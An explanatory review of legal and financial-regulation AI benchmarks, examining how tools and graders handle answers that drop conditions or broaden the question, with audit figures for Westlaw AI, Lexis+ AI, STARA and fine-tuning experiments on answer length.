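In law, dropping one condition from a question can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from state unemployment insurance in the US. Vermont's code, for instance, still contains a rule that claimants for extended benefits must have earned at least one and a half times the wages of their best quarter, but the rule covers only benefit years that began between January 1988 and March 1993. An agent that ignores the dates would report it as current law.

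A tool can also go wrong by relying on a provision that shares most of a question's terms but doesn't answer it. Suppose someone asks whether Utah lets people keep benefits that the state overpaid by its own mistake. A section of Utah's code covers this kind of mistake, but it only stops the state from recovering its legal fees. The person still owes the money. A statement about states in general will also be wrong for some of them wherever their laws differ. Questions about European financial rules are sensitive to scope in much the same way. This sensitivity helps researchers because a legal answer that drops a condition is often wrong, not just too long, and a grader can catch the error.

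### Fifty-state surveys of unemployment law

Afane and colleagues at Stanford tested three tools on LaborBench, a set of questions built from a US Department of Labor survey of state laws. Government attorneys take more than six months to compile each edition of the survey. The audit used 1,647 yes-or-no questions of 40 types, each about whether a particular state has a particular provision. Two of the tools, Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI, are the survey features of the leading commercial legal databases. The third, STARA (Statutory Research Assistant), is an academic tool that some of the auditors helped build. It splits a state's code into provisions, attaches the definitions and cross-references each provision depends on, and uses a language model to identify the relevant ones. STARA takes about 3.3 hours to answer one question for all fifty states, while the vendors of the commercial tools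 advertise surveys in minutes.

Here precision and recall refer to yes answers, and a false positive is a yes where the survey has a no.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers yes | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | – |
| Best system in an earlier test | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.66 | – |
| Westlaw AI | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 596 |
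| Lexis+ AI | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 97 |
| STARA | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 181 |
| STARA, after correcting the survey | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 46 |

Westlaw AI was probably a little more precise than a system that always answers yes, although this table shows it as no more precise. The published figures for the always-yes system don't fit the other rows. The precision, recall and false positives for Westlaw AI and for STARA each imply that the survey's answer was yes for about 660 questions, or 40%, so always answering yes would give a precision of about 0.40. By the same calculation, Westlaw AI answered yes to roughly 60% of the questions whose answer in the survey was no, compared with 18% for STARA and 10% for Lexis+ AI. Lexis+ AI instead missed most of the provisions in the survey.

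These counts don't measure broadening directly, because a tool can give a false yes either by accepting a related provision, which amounts to dropping a condition, or by making up a rule. Telling the two causes apart requires reading the answers.

### Deducting food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits

One question type asks whether a state has authority to recover overpaid food stamps by deducting the amount from a person's unemployment benefits. A provision justifies a yes only if the debt comes from food stamps and the deduction comes from unemployment benefits. Alaska has no such provision, but Westlaw AI answered yes for Alaska and cited four provisions.

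| What the cited provision covers | Food-stamp debt? | Deduction from unemployment benefits? |
|---|---|---|
| Deducting child support from unemployment benefits | No | Yes |
| Arrangements with other states for paying unemployment benefits | No | No |
| Recovering unemployment benefits paid in error | No | Yes |
| Collecting food-stamp debts within the food-stamp programme | Yes | No |

Together these provisions answer a wider question of whether Alaska can deduct some debts from unemployment benefits and can collect food-stamp debts somehow. Westlaw AI presented that answer as a yes to the narrow question. The change was not entirely silent, because the tool's answer included the fact that the first statute "explicitly addresses child support". But it then treated the statute as a sign that the state could make other deductions too. A lawyer would have to read past the opening "TRUE" to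 spot the gap.

Of Westlaw AI's 21 apparent false positives on this question, 20 were errors. Afane and colleagues traced these errors to repeated confusion over child-support statutes, recovery of unemployment overpayments, and arrangements between states. In each case the tool accepted a provision that met only some of the question's conditions. STARA made one such mistake, accepting a Michigan statute that lets agencies share information about food stamps but doesn't authorize deductions.

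Other question types produced a different mix of errors. One question asks whether a state offers an alternative period for people who haven't earned enough to qualify for benefits in the period that states normally look at. The survey lists 38 states that do, and Westlaw AI listed 49. For Indiana and Kentucky, it cited a rule for workers who had been injured on the job, so it answered a question about special periods in general. For Louisiana and Mississippi, it cited sections that only define or rely on the normal period, and wrongly stated that they created an alternative. On whether employers can lower their tax rate through voluntary payments, Westlaw AI added 16 states to the survey's list, all incorrectly. For Tennessee, it invented a 120-day deadline that doesn't appear in the cited statute, which is a different error from broadening the question. Nobody has sorted the 596 false positives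 by cause.

A yes-or-no grade can also hide a poor basis for a correct answer. Lexis+ AI named three states on the food-stamp question, and Afane and colleagues count all three as correct, but its entry for New Hampshire describes a self-employment programme and adds that the statute doesn't explicitly address food-stamp debts. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) measures this mismatch on multiple-choice legal questions. The four models it tested, all small or old, chose the right answer without naming the governing provision in 24% to 63% of responses. The prompt asked for reasoning but not citations, so the models didn't fail to follow instructions, but a correct choice is still weak evidence that a model found the deciding provision.

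### When the broader answer was right

Afane and colleagues checked all 181 of STARA's apparent false positives against the statutes and found that 135 were real provisions the government attorneys had missed. For example, the attorneys' survey lists financial hardship as California's only ground for letting people keep overpaid benefits. California's code also lets people keep them when recovery would be unfair to someone who was not at fault, or when an employer induced the overpayment. A tool that reported these two grounds would seem to have read the question too broadly, although its answer would be more accurate than the survey's. Any count of surplus answers can include correct ones if the answer key is incomplete.

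Gaps in the survey account for a much smaller share of Westlaw AI's apparent errors. Across three question types that the auditors reviewed closely, only 5 of its 47 apparent false positives were real provisions, compared with 7 of 9 for STARA. Even if Westlaw AI had found all 135 of the provisions that STARA found, its precision would rise only to about 0.61. It might have found others that STARA missed, but the auditors didn't check most of its answers because there were too many. STARA's corrected scores therefore aren't comparable with the commercial tools' uncorrected scores.

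Two of STARA's remaining 46 false positives cited the law of the wrong state, and the other 44 were errors of reasoning. Many of those 44 involved expired rules, and the questions hadn't specified whether such rules counted. When asked how Michigan calculates weekly benefits, STARA described a method and stated that it applies to benefit years beginning before October 2000, so a reader could tell the rule was old. The answer received the same grade as if STARA had presented the rule as current, because yes-or-no scoring doesn't account for disclosure.

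### The 300-character limit

Westlaw AI accepts queries of up to 300 characters, whereas Lexis+ AI accepts 5,000, so Afane and colleagues had to cut most of the background from the questions they gave Westlaw AI. One question asks whether a state's rules on farm workers differ from the federal ones. The full version includes more than 1,500 characters of context defining a farm and agricultural labour and explaining what counts as a difference. The Westlaw AI version has just the federal thresholds and an instruction to answer yes only if the state's thresholds or weeks differ. In another published comparison, one version asks about drug and alcohol provisions and the other about gross misconduct, though the mismatch may be a mistake in the paper.

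Some of Westlaw AI's false positives may be due to the limit. But the limit doesn't explain the food-stamp errors well, because that question is short and the tool's answer for Alaska restates both of the question's conditions. For questions that depend on long definitions, the audit can't separate the effect of the limit from the tool's tendency to answer yes. Giving Lexis+ AI and STARA the same shortened questions would help separate the two.

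The breadth of a request may also affect accuracy. The auditors asked both commercial tools 24 questions about groups excluded from unemployment insurance, first as part of a fifty-state survey and again for a few states at a time. Westlaw AI answered yes every time and got seven questions wrong. Lexis+ AI changed half of its answers, and its accuracy rose from 66% in the full survey to 83% with no more than three states per request.

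### Accurate answers that don't address the question

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Stanford audit, graded written answers instead of yes-or-no verdicts. It tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) on 202 legal questions. The tests ran from March to May 2024, so the results describe early versions of these products. The Westlaw product was a general research assistant, not the survey feature in the LaborBench audit.

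People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand as hallucinated, accurate or incomplete. A hallucinated answer contains a false statement or cites a source that doesn't support the answer. An accurate answer is correct and has suitable sources. An incomplete answer is a refusal or a correct answer without sources.

An answer that is true but too broad could be graded either incomplete or accurate. Magesh and colleagues count "accurate but unresponsive information" as incomplete, along with refusals. But they count an answer as correct if it contains correct information that doesn't fully address the question. Suppose the tenant who asked about notice under a lease received four accurate, well-sourced paragraphs on notice law. A grader could mark that answer incomplete if they considered it irrelevant, or accurate if they considered it a partial response. The share of incomplete answers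 (18% for Lexis+ AI, 25% for Westlaw and 62% for Ask Practical Law AI) therefore doesn't measure how often the tools broadened the question, and it may leave out some of the broadest answers.

Some of the hallucinations involved a dropped condition. One question was whether people under domestic-violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, the territory of one federal appeals court. Ask Practical Law AI answered yes. The article it cited describes a federal ban on such people possessing guns, but also the Fifth Circuit's ruling that the ban was unconstitutional. (The Supreme Court reversed that ruling soon after the test.) The tool had given the national rule in answer to a question about one region. Sources that didn't apply to the question contributed to 23% to 38% of hallucinations, depending on the product. This category also includes errors other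 than dropped conditions, such as citing a case on tax deadlines in an answer about bankruptcy.

In the Stanford tests, Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, and a third of them contained a hallucination. Lexis+ AI averaged 219 words and Ask Practical Law AI 175, and each hallucinated on slightly more than one question in six. Magesh and colleagues suggest that length contributed to Westlaw's higher rate, but Lexis+ AI wrote longer answers than Ask Practical Law AI without hallucinating much more often. Thomson Reuters responded that it was confident that Westlaw gives "the most complete, well-grounded, and accurate responses", and a company that promotes its product as complete has a commercial reason to accept longer answers.

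### What a grading scale for lawyers rewards

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared four AI products (Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT) with practising lawyers on 200 research questions from law firms. Vals AI collected the products' answers in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and "appropriateness", which covers clarity, presentation and suitable length, only 10%.

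Accuracy and sources each get up to three points and appropriateness up to two. If the points convert to percentages in proportion, the scale sets the following prices:

| Fault | Loss out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A minor omission from the reference answer | 16.7 |
| Valid sources, but weaker than those in the reference answer | 13.3 |
| Far too long for the question | 5 |

Under these rules, an answer that is too long loses a third as many points as one with a minor omission. Someone unsure of what the reference answer contains would gain on average from adding correct material whenever it had more than a 30% chance of preventing such an omission, even if it made the answer far too long. Extra sources lose no points if they are relevant and valid. The scale deters scope substitution much more than additions, because an answer that gets the substance wrong scores zero for accuracy and so loses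 half the total.

The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. Vals AI attributes part of the gap to the lawyers' shorter and more direct answers, which sometimes left out elements of the reference answer. On a question about whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organizations, the lawyers scored 18% because they didn't properly explain the exceptions, while the AI products explained them and scored 80% to 100%. An answer without the exceptions would mislead a nonprofit that falls under one, so this result doesn't show that graders prefer padding. On a question about two specific thresholds in a financial rule, graders did deduct points from overly long answers, but all scores were still at least 98%.

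Vals AI tested fifty-state surveys with a single question, and every participant struggled with it. Counsel Stack timed out, and Alexi summarized a secondary source without looking up each state's law. ChatGPT's and the lawyers' answers were correct in substance but poorly sourced. Scores were 14 points lower on average on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, though ChatGPT's were no lower than usual.

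The date can affect the answer to such a survey. In one published example, the question was how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The reference answer was three as of March 2025, with a note that one of them, Colorado, had repealed its law effective July 1. ChatGPT named the other two. Vals AI collected the answers in July, so an answer of two could reflect either the law in force or a failure to find Colorado.

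Neither Westlaw nor Lexis was in the study, and Vals AI let companies withdraw before publication. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that vLex, a legal research company, declined because it considered the test unsuitable for enterprise tools. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of evidence on legal AI, observes that such evaluations appear slowly, cover few products and measure different tasks. The underlying models have also changed greatly since these tests. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) leaderboard, scoring 88.6% on a set of legal reasoning tasks. But most of those tasks supply the text to analyse, so a high score doesn't show that a model can find the provision that decides a question.

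### Answers on topic but without legal support

Checking that a cited source exists and is on topic will not catch an answer like Westlaw AI's on Alaska. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, propose checking each important claim for "legal warrant". A claim has warrant if its source exists, supports the claim, applies to the user's situation, is current, and carries the legal authority the answer attributes to it.

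The main example is a user who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. An AI system says yes and cites a real rule that sets a 30-day deadline for federal civil appeals. However, another part of the same rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The system ignores who the opponent was, so it answers a question about civil cases in general. Its answer would have been correct if the user had lost to a private company.

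Three of the labels in the proposal identify sources that don't fit the question:

- **Partial support:** the source supports a narrower claim than the answer makes. The 30-day rule supports "ordinary civil appeals are due in 30 days" but not "your appeal is due in 30 days".
- **No address:** the source is on topic but silent on the point. Alaska's regulation on collecting food-stamp debts would fit this label.
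- **Out of scope:** the source doesn't apply because of its place, date, legal status or stage of proceedings. Vermont's expired rule on extended benefits would fit.

Taranukhin and Shwartz also grade how a system responds when its support is incomplete. It may answer, narrow the answer, ask for a missing fact, warn the user, correct a false premise or abstain. Narrowing means giving the part of the answer that the law supports and stating the condition under which it applies. If a tenant asks about the deadline for a housing claim without saying where they live, the system should ask. InsufficiencyBench found that models often failed to do this. A blanket refusal fails when the system could have given a useful narrower answer.

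To try out the labels, Taranukhin and Shwartz themselves wrote three answers to each of six difficult questions. All 18 answers pass the checks for real and relevant sources, but only seven pass the checks on how they respond. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote six of those seven as models of good practice, and the seventh is the 30-day answer in the case against a private company. Because they chose the questions and wrote the answers, the result shows that the labels can separate good answers from merely plausible ones, but it doesn't show how often real tools fail. They say that testing real tools is the next step.

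Checking for warrant would catch a wider answer that lacks support for the user's case, but not one that adds supported claims nobody requested. One of the proposed scores could even improve with padding. It gives each claim a weight *w* for the harm it could do if wrong, and calculates

error = (total *w* of unsupported, overbroad or out-of-scope claims) / (total *w* of all claims)

Suppose the wrong 30-day deadline has a weight of 3. An answer containing only that claim has an error of 1. If the system adds six supported claims about appeal procedure with a weight of 1 each, the error falls to 3/9, or 0.33, but the user still has the wrong deadline. The separate grade for how the system responds limits this effect, because an answer that presents an unsupported deadline as settled law gets zero on that grade regardless of its other claims.

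## Answers to financial and other regulatory questions

Companies that are unsure how a European financial rule applies to them can ask the European Banking Authority or the European Securities and Markets Authority, which both publish their answers. Many of the questions concern a single paragraph of one law, so it is easy to compare an answer that strays from the question with an official answer that keeps to it. For *FinRegQA-EU*, Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,138 of these questions and gave them to two open models, each with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

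The prompt named the law, the topic, the provision at issue and the background to each question. It also told the models to address the specific subject matter and "not answer a more general version of the question". Three model judges then compared each answer with the official one and scored it from 1 to 5 on four dimensions. The table shows their average scores.

| Regulator | Model | Accuracy | Completeness | Topic coherence | Citation quality |
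|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Llama 3.3 | 2.40 | 2.32 | 4.57 | 3.29 |
| Banking | Apertus | 2.13 | 2.12 | 4.38 | 2.89 |
| Securities | Llama 3.3 | 2.27 | 2.11 | 4.47 | 3.14 |
| Securities | Apertus | 1.94 | 1.86 | 4.12 | 2.48 |

Rakhmasari and colleagues conclude that staying on topic is easy and being correct is harder, but an answer can be on topic and still not answer the question.

### Why a topic score can miss a changed question

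An answer scores 5 for topic coherence if it keeps to the topic and subject matter without drifting into neighbouring areas of regulation, and 4 if it "addresses a broader scope that still fully covers the topic". Broadening can therefore lower the score by as little as one point. Scope substitution may lower it by no more than that, because a wider question usually belongs to the same topic as the narrow one.

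Strong customer authentication is a rule that makes payment companies check a payer's identity in at least two ways. One of the test questions is whether the rule applies when a customer pays an invoice with money from a credit line, and the official answer is that it does. An answer that only explained when the rule applies to payments in general would be on topic, but it should get a low score for completeness because it leaves out credit lines, the main point of the question.

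Scope substitution would therefore produce high coherence and low completeness, the pattern in the table, but so would a wrong answer to the right question. For example, "No, the rule does not cover credit lines" is on topic but misses the main point. Rakhmasari and colleagues didn't sort the low-scoring answers by cause, so the scores don't show how often the models broadened a question. They also didn't run the models without the instruction to avoid general answers, so the scores don't show whether it helped.

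The accuracy score may also reflect some broadening. The judges had to mark as an error any specific claim that the official answer didn't support, however plausible. A true statement about something the regulator didn't discuss could therefore lower an answer's accuracy score.

*Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether a judge notices a changed question, using questions about Indian mutual funds that have several correct answers depending on what the user means. Over the same three years, for example, one fund returned 14.72% a year to investors who bought it directly and 13.97% to those who bought it through a distributor. A model that gives one of these figures without specifying which kind of investor it applies to has silently chosen one interpretation of the question.

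Yadav and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol judge 162 answers from three other models. When the judge had the data and a description of each data field, it caught 40 of 44 answers that presented a figure as something it wasn't, but it passed 42 of 52 answers that silently chose one reading of a vague question. The result doesn't measure broadening, because the answering models swapped one specific question for another, but a broadened answer can pass a fact-check in the same way.

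In another test, an agent had to work out how much an investor living outside India would receive from a sale after the tax withheld from non-residents. In one set of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro looked up the investor's status all 15 times, but in 14 of them it did not apply this narrowing condition and repeated a figure that a tool had calculated for residents. However, Yadav and colleagues chose this model because it had failed in earlier trials. Two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered correctly in all 20 of their runs.

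Making a model compare the question with the data before answering reduced these errors. With one open model, wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53, mostly because the model asked the user for clarification 33 times instead of once. However, its plainly correct answers also fell, from 11 to none.

### What the judges rewarded after fine-tuning

Rakhmasari and colleagues also used the judges' scores to train a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. They kept 359 questions on which all three judges preferred the same large model's answer and at least one judge saw a gap of 1.5 points or more. They then made the rejected answers worse by swapping in the wrong law or article, or inserting an invented citation or rule.

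They trained the small model in four ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to imitate the preferred answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and two variants, Dr. DPO and GRPO, taught it to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. (GRPO here means group robust preference optimization, not the reinforcement-learning method with the same initials.)

Besides the judges' scores, the study calculated a citation F1, which compares the legal references in an answer with those in the official answer. The table shows the results on 100 new questions.

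| Training | Judge score | Citation F1 | Citations per answer | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.959 | 0.245 | – | – |
| Supervised | 2.281 | 0.181 | 5.11 | 300 |
| DPO | 2.085 | 0.229 | 1.59 | 237 |
| Dr. DPO | 2.074 | 0.223 | 1.93 | 223 |
| GRPO | 2.056 | 0.229 | 1.79 | 200 |

The supervised model had the best judge score but the worst citation F1. The judges' score for its citation quality rose by 0.42 points while its references moved further from the official ones. This is good evidence that a model judge's citation scores can't replace checking the citations.

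Rakhmasari and colleagues attribute the supervised model's advantage almost entirely to citation quality, but its topic coherence rose even more, by 0.53 points. Completeness rose by 0.31 and accuracy by only 0.02, to 1.59 out of 5. Training led the judges to rate the answers as better cited and more relevant, but most answers were still badly wrong.

The study infers that the judges mistook a large number of citations for good support. The supervised model also wrote the longest answers, so length is another possible explanation, as it was for research reports. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) analysed the two factors separately in four other judges. More citations lowered an answer's chance of winning with two of them and had no significant effect with the other two, Gemma and Qwen. Gemma and Qwen strongly preferred longer answers, and two of the three judges in *FinRegQA-EU*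 come from those model families.

Every citation that isn't in the official answer lowers a model's citation F1, so the score can fall when an answer covers more law than the regulator did. The low F1 therefore doesn't prove that the extra citations were invented. Suppose the official answer cites two provisions, and a model cites both plus three others. Its precision is 0.4, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.57, whether the other three are fabricated, irrelevant or sound. A model that cites only one of the official provisions gets an F1 of 0.67.

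Other evidence suggests that models cite real sources that don't support the claim more often than they invent sources. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 45.2% of 5,140 citations from 15 models pointed to a real provision that didn't support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to a provision that doesn't exist. The share of correct citations ranged from 23.1% for the weakest model to 90.3% for GPT-5.4, so results from a model with 3 billion parameters are a poor guide to how a leading model will perform.

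The supervised model answered the question about credit lines in 415 words with seven citations. It stated the rule backwards, argued that the law didn't explicitly address credit lines, cited general guidance, suggested asking the regulators, and tentatively concluded that the rule should apply. The GRPO model answered correctly in 24 words. The longer answer drifted towards general material but still addressed the narrow question, so its main faults were that it was wrong and wordy.

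The experiment provides little evidence on whether a reward for completeness causes broadening, because it didn't use one. The supervised model learned to imitate answers from models more than twenty times its size, which had instructions to cite a provision for every substantive claim. A small model can learn to cite often without learning which provisions are relevant. The models trained with the three preference methods, which all used the same judges' choices, gave fewer than two citations per answer, possibly because many rejected answers contained an inserted citation or claim, which would teach a model to avoid additions. The differences between these three methods may be due to chance, since the experiment used one small model and 100 test questions, and the results have no margins of error.

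### Exhaustive answers and wider answers

Regulatory questions sometimes need more than a short answer with one citation. A rule may depend on a definition in another law, or have an exception several articles later, and a company that misses either can break the law. In *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering*, Ju and Lee (2026) therefore hold that an answer needs every article that governs the question, a complete set they call a citation closure. Their benchmark has 231 questions about South Korea's rules on research funding, which are spread over several levels of law, from statutes down to a manual.

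In one question, an institution that doesn't state its type asks how large a performance bonus it may pay out of its indirect costs. The answer key requires four articles. The table shows which of them the asker needs, and how this would change if the asker were a university.

| Article | What it provides | Type of institution not stated | Asker is a university |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | Government-funded institutes: at most 10% of the institution's total indirect costs | Needed | Needed |
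| 51 | Universities: Article 43 applies | Needed | Needed |
| 59 | Other non-profits: Article 43 applies | Needed | Not needed |
| 69 | Companies: at most 10% of the project's indirect costs | Needed | Not needed |

An exhaustive answer to a narrow question includes every rule that could change the answer for someone in the asker's position. Adding rules that could change the answer only for other people broadens the question. If a university asks about its bonus, the answer should include Article 43, which is written for government institutes, because the article on universities depends on it. The limit for companies should be left out, even though it concerns the same bonus and appears in the same regulation.

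To judge whether an answer is too broad, a grader therefore has to know which facts the user supplied. The number of articles in the answer doesn't show this. When an important fact is missing, a model can ask for it or cover each possibility. Ju and Lee's system covered each possibility and explained that the limit depends on the type of institution. If it had covered all four types without that explanation, the user would have had to work out which limit applies.

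Ju and Lee built their answer keys with fixed rules that sometimes add too many articles. One rule, for example, adds the parallel articles for all four types of institution. Four practitioners checked 60 of the keys and found unneeded articles in 20% of them and missing articles in none, counting only problems that at least two of them reported. The sample included official questions, but all the overlong keys were for questions that a language model had written. An agent graded against such a key would lose points for correctly leaving out an article, so a benchmark meant to reward exhaustive answers can end up rewarding overly broad ones.

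Ju and Lee want complete sets of articles but consider a false citation worse than a missing one. Their system has the model list each claim under the article that supports it. With a 35-billion-parameter model, this format raised citation precision from 57.0% to 68.0% and lowered recall from 56.3% to 53.6%. A single standard of completeness would not suit both the Korean rules and the US health privacy rules, and Ju and Lee gave the model different instructions for each. For the Korean rules, it had to look for exceptions whenever the question left a condition open. For the US rules, it had to "cite minimally", normally one rule per question.

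#### A completeness score without the question

A score called RePASs, which researchers use for questions about Abu Dhabi's financial rulebooks, doesn't distinguish exhaustive answers from wider ones at all. *RIRAG* (2024) defines it as

RePASs = (*E* − *C* + *O* + 1) / 3

where *E* measures how well the retrieved passages support the answer's sentences, *C* measures how far they contradict them, and *O* is the share of the obligations in those passages that the answer covers. The question isn't in the formula. It affects the score only through the passages that the system retrieves, so if a search brings back rules on a wider subject, an answer has to cover the wider subject to get full marks.

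Chasandras, Chlapanis and Androutsopoulos (2024), in *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025*, exploited this by extracting the obligations from the retrieved passages and pasting them together. The result was a string of excerpts that didn't answer the question directly, but it scored 0.947, compared with 0.859 for human experts and 0.583 for a system using GPT-4o. They did this to expose the weakness, so the score doesn't show that ordinary systems behave this way.

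Later work trained models towards similar behaviour for practical reasons. Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, fine-tuned three small models on answers that listed every obligation in the supplied passages, or said so when the passages didn't settle the question. RePASs rose for all three. Before generating an answer, the system discarded weakly relevant passages, because each one would have added obligations that the answer was expected to cover. This filter limits broadening only as well as the search system can judge relevance. A model that received no passages cited nothing and misstated obligations, yet its RePASs was within 0.011 of the full system's, so a higher RePASs is weak evidence of a better answer.

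### When people accept the broader answer

Grading against an official answer takes the question into account, but a judge may then treat any difference from that answer as a fault. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) collected 876 questions that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency, along with the agency's replies. GPT-4o graded answers from several models, including its own. An answer passed if it was factually correct and comprehensive enough compared with the official reply.

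Two of the researchers then graded GPT-4o's answers and agreed with the judge on 88.3% of them. The table shows the percentage of answers in each group.

| | People accepted | People rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passed | 61.2 | 0.9 |
| Judge failed | 10.8 | 27.1 |

The judge failed 15% of the answers that people accepted, but passed only 3% of those they rejected. Chae and colleagues say the wrongly passed answers were often generic. In their example, someone asks when a military building needs its first fire inspection if nobody knows when it was approved for use. The agency replied that they should ask the Ministry of National Defense for the date. GPT-4o recommended checking the regulations or asking the fire authorities, and the judge accepted this more general advice. Such cases were rare, however, and in their commentary on this one the researchers defend the model's advice as sound.

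They say that answers were wrongly failed mainly because GPT-4o gave more specific detail than a brief official reply. Their example is better described as task broadening. The user asks whether any part of a vehicle ramp that is open to the outside air can go without fire detectors. The agency replies that the ramp may fall under an exemption for places with outside airflow, and recommends consulting the local fire station. GPT-4o instead lists all eight exemptions in the technical standard, including those for bathrooms, places with corrosive gas and foundries.

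The list answers the wider question of where detectors aren't required. It includes the relevant exemption, so the model didn't fully substitute one question for another, but it doesn't tell the user which of the eight exemptions applies to a ramp. The human graders accepted the answer as correct and useful, but the judge failed it. Chae and colleagues think the judge was too strict. The judge may have been right to fail the answer, but its reason was wrong if it objected to any departure from the official reply.

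One example can't show how often people prefer the broader answer. The paper also contradicts itself about what the judge disliked, because elsewhere it says the judge failed accurate answers for having too little detail. The human graders had the official reply and the relevant law, so they could see at once which exemption mattered, while the person asking about the ramp would have had only the list.

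## A training experiment on avoiding short answers

Zhang, Lei and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning caused the failures in *Inverse IFEval*. Jiarui Han (2026) studied a related question in *Boundary Suppression Asymmetry in Post-trained Assistants* by training three versions of one small model on the same requests, then telling each to keep its answers narrow.

The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, has 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by the standards of 2026. Han used supervised fine-tuning on 240 requests in Chinese, with a different set of example answers for each version:

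- **Baseline:** answer the question directly and in proportion.
- **Anti-short:** avoid saying too little, and add context or related help when a short answer would not be enough.
- **Minimal:** give only the minimum sufficient answer.

### Whether users can pull an answer back

Han wanted to know whether users can still get a narrow answer when they ask for one, not how long answers are by default. Suppose one model writes 200 characters by default and 25 when told to keep to the question, while another writes 60 and 45. The second model would score better on YapBench, which Borisov and colleagues designed to measure how much longer than necessary default answers are. But only users of the first model can easily get a short answer.

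The main test used 50 new prompts with three narrowing instructions. The table shows the average length of the answers in Chinese characters.

| Instruction | Baseline | Anti-short | Minimal | Anti-short minus baseline | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be informative without rambling | 23.44 | 33.78 | 28.74 | 10.34 | 1.78 to 19.84 |
| Cover only the current request | 22.16 | 40.38 | 27.28 | 18.22 | 7.96 to 31.68 |
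| Do not add unasked help | 24.10 | 28.64 | 26.96 | 4.54 | −0.48 to 9.78 |

The anti-short version wrote nearly twice as much as the baseline when told to cover only the current request. The difference was only 18 Chinese characters, or roughly a dozen English words. The gap was weakest under the instruction not to add unasked help, where the interval includes zero. The minimal version wrote slightly more than the baseline under all three instructions, although Han had trained it to give the minimum.

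In this test, each version also had its own system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), which might have caused some of the difference. Han trained the versions again with one shared system prompt. The gap between anti-short and baseline, averaged over the three instructions, was then 43.55 characters, with an interval of 37.35 to 49.61. In a larger, 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gap was 48.62 characters. The minimal version now wrote the shortest answers at both sizes. These results are the study's best evidence that the example answers themselves caused the difference.

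Han argues that if training had changed only the default length, narrowing instructions should have brought the versions closer together. The main comparison doesn't include default lengths, so it can't show whether the versions moved closer. Some of the smaller tests suggest that the instructions had little effect on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. In seven pairs of instructions, one asking for less and the other for more, the anti-short version and the baseline each wrote more in response to the narrowing instruction five times, and only the minimal version wrote less every time.

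One explanation is that the small model mostly writes at the length it learned, whatever the user asks. Users still couldn't get a shorter answer, but the cause would be weak instruction following in general, not a special resistance to narrowing. Han's claim that some habits are easy to invoke but hard to suppress needs evidence of both, and in these tests the anti-short version didn't reliably respond to requests for more either.

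### Planning too much and failing to stop

Han distinguishes two ways an answer can become too long. In a planning failure, the model includes too much content before it reaches a sufficient answer. In a stopping failure, it reaches a sufficient answer and keeps writing. For the lease question, a planning failure would be "Notice periods vary, and statutes often set a minimum, but this lease requires 60 days." A stopping failure would be "60 days, under clause 14. Landlords have to give notice too."

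Of the two, only a planning failure can become scope substitution, which happens if the model never mentions the 60 days. In a stopping failure, the user already has the answer to the narrow question.

#### Compressing and removing content

A model should be able to shorten an answer that is long only because it is wordy without losing information, but if the answer contains too much content, the model has to leave something out. Han tested both kinds of shortening and reports that removing content helped the main anti-short version more than compressing did. The table gives average lengths for two other models. Han trained and tested the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 in English, so its character counts aren't comparable with the Chinese ones.

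| Model and version | Original | Same information, compressed | Content removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, baseline | 278.0 | 172.9 | 99.8 |
| SmolLM2, anti-short | 337.1 | 251.7 | 117.5 |
| Qwen 7B, baseline | 32.6 | 27.8 | 31.3 |
| Qwen 7B, anti-short | 100.6 | 79.3 | 83.1 |

In SmolLM2, compression shortened the anti-short answers by 25% and the baseline's by 38%, while removing content shortened both by about 65%. Much of the surplus was therefore content, and removing it nearly closed the gap between the versions. The larger Qwen model doesn't fit this explanation, because removing content shortened its anti-short answers slightly less than compression did. Han treats the test only as supporting evidence because the results depend on the prompt and the model.

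#### Continuing after a sufficient answer

To look for stopping failures, Han started each answer with text that already answered the question and let the model continue, so the best thing the model could do was stop.

| | Baseline | Anti-short | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B: stopped at once, out of 100 | 62 | 48 | 63 |
| 1.5B: average characters added | 2.54 | 4.08 | 2.51 |
| 7B: stopped at once, out of 100 | 49 | 3 | 71 |
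| 7B: average characters added | 11.40 | 52.90 | 6.89 |

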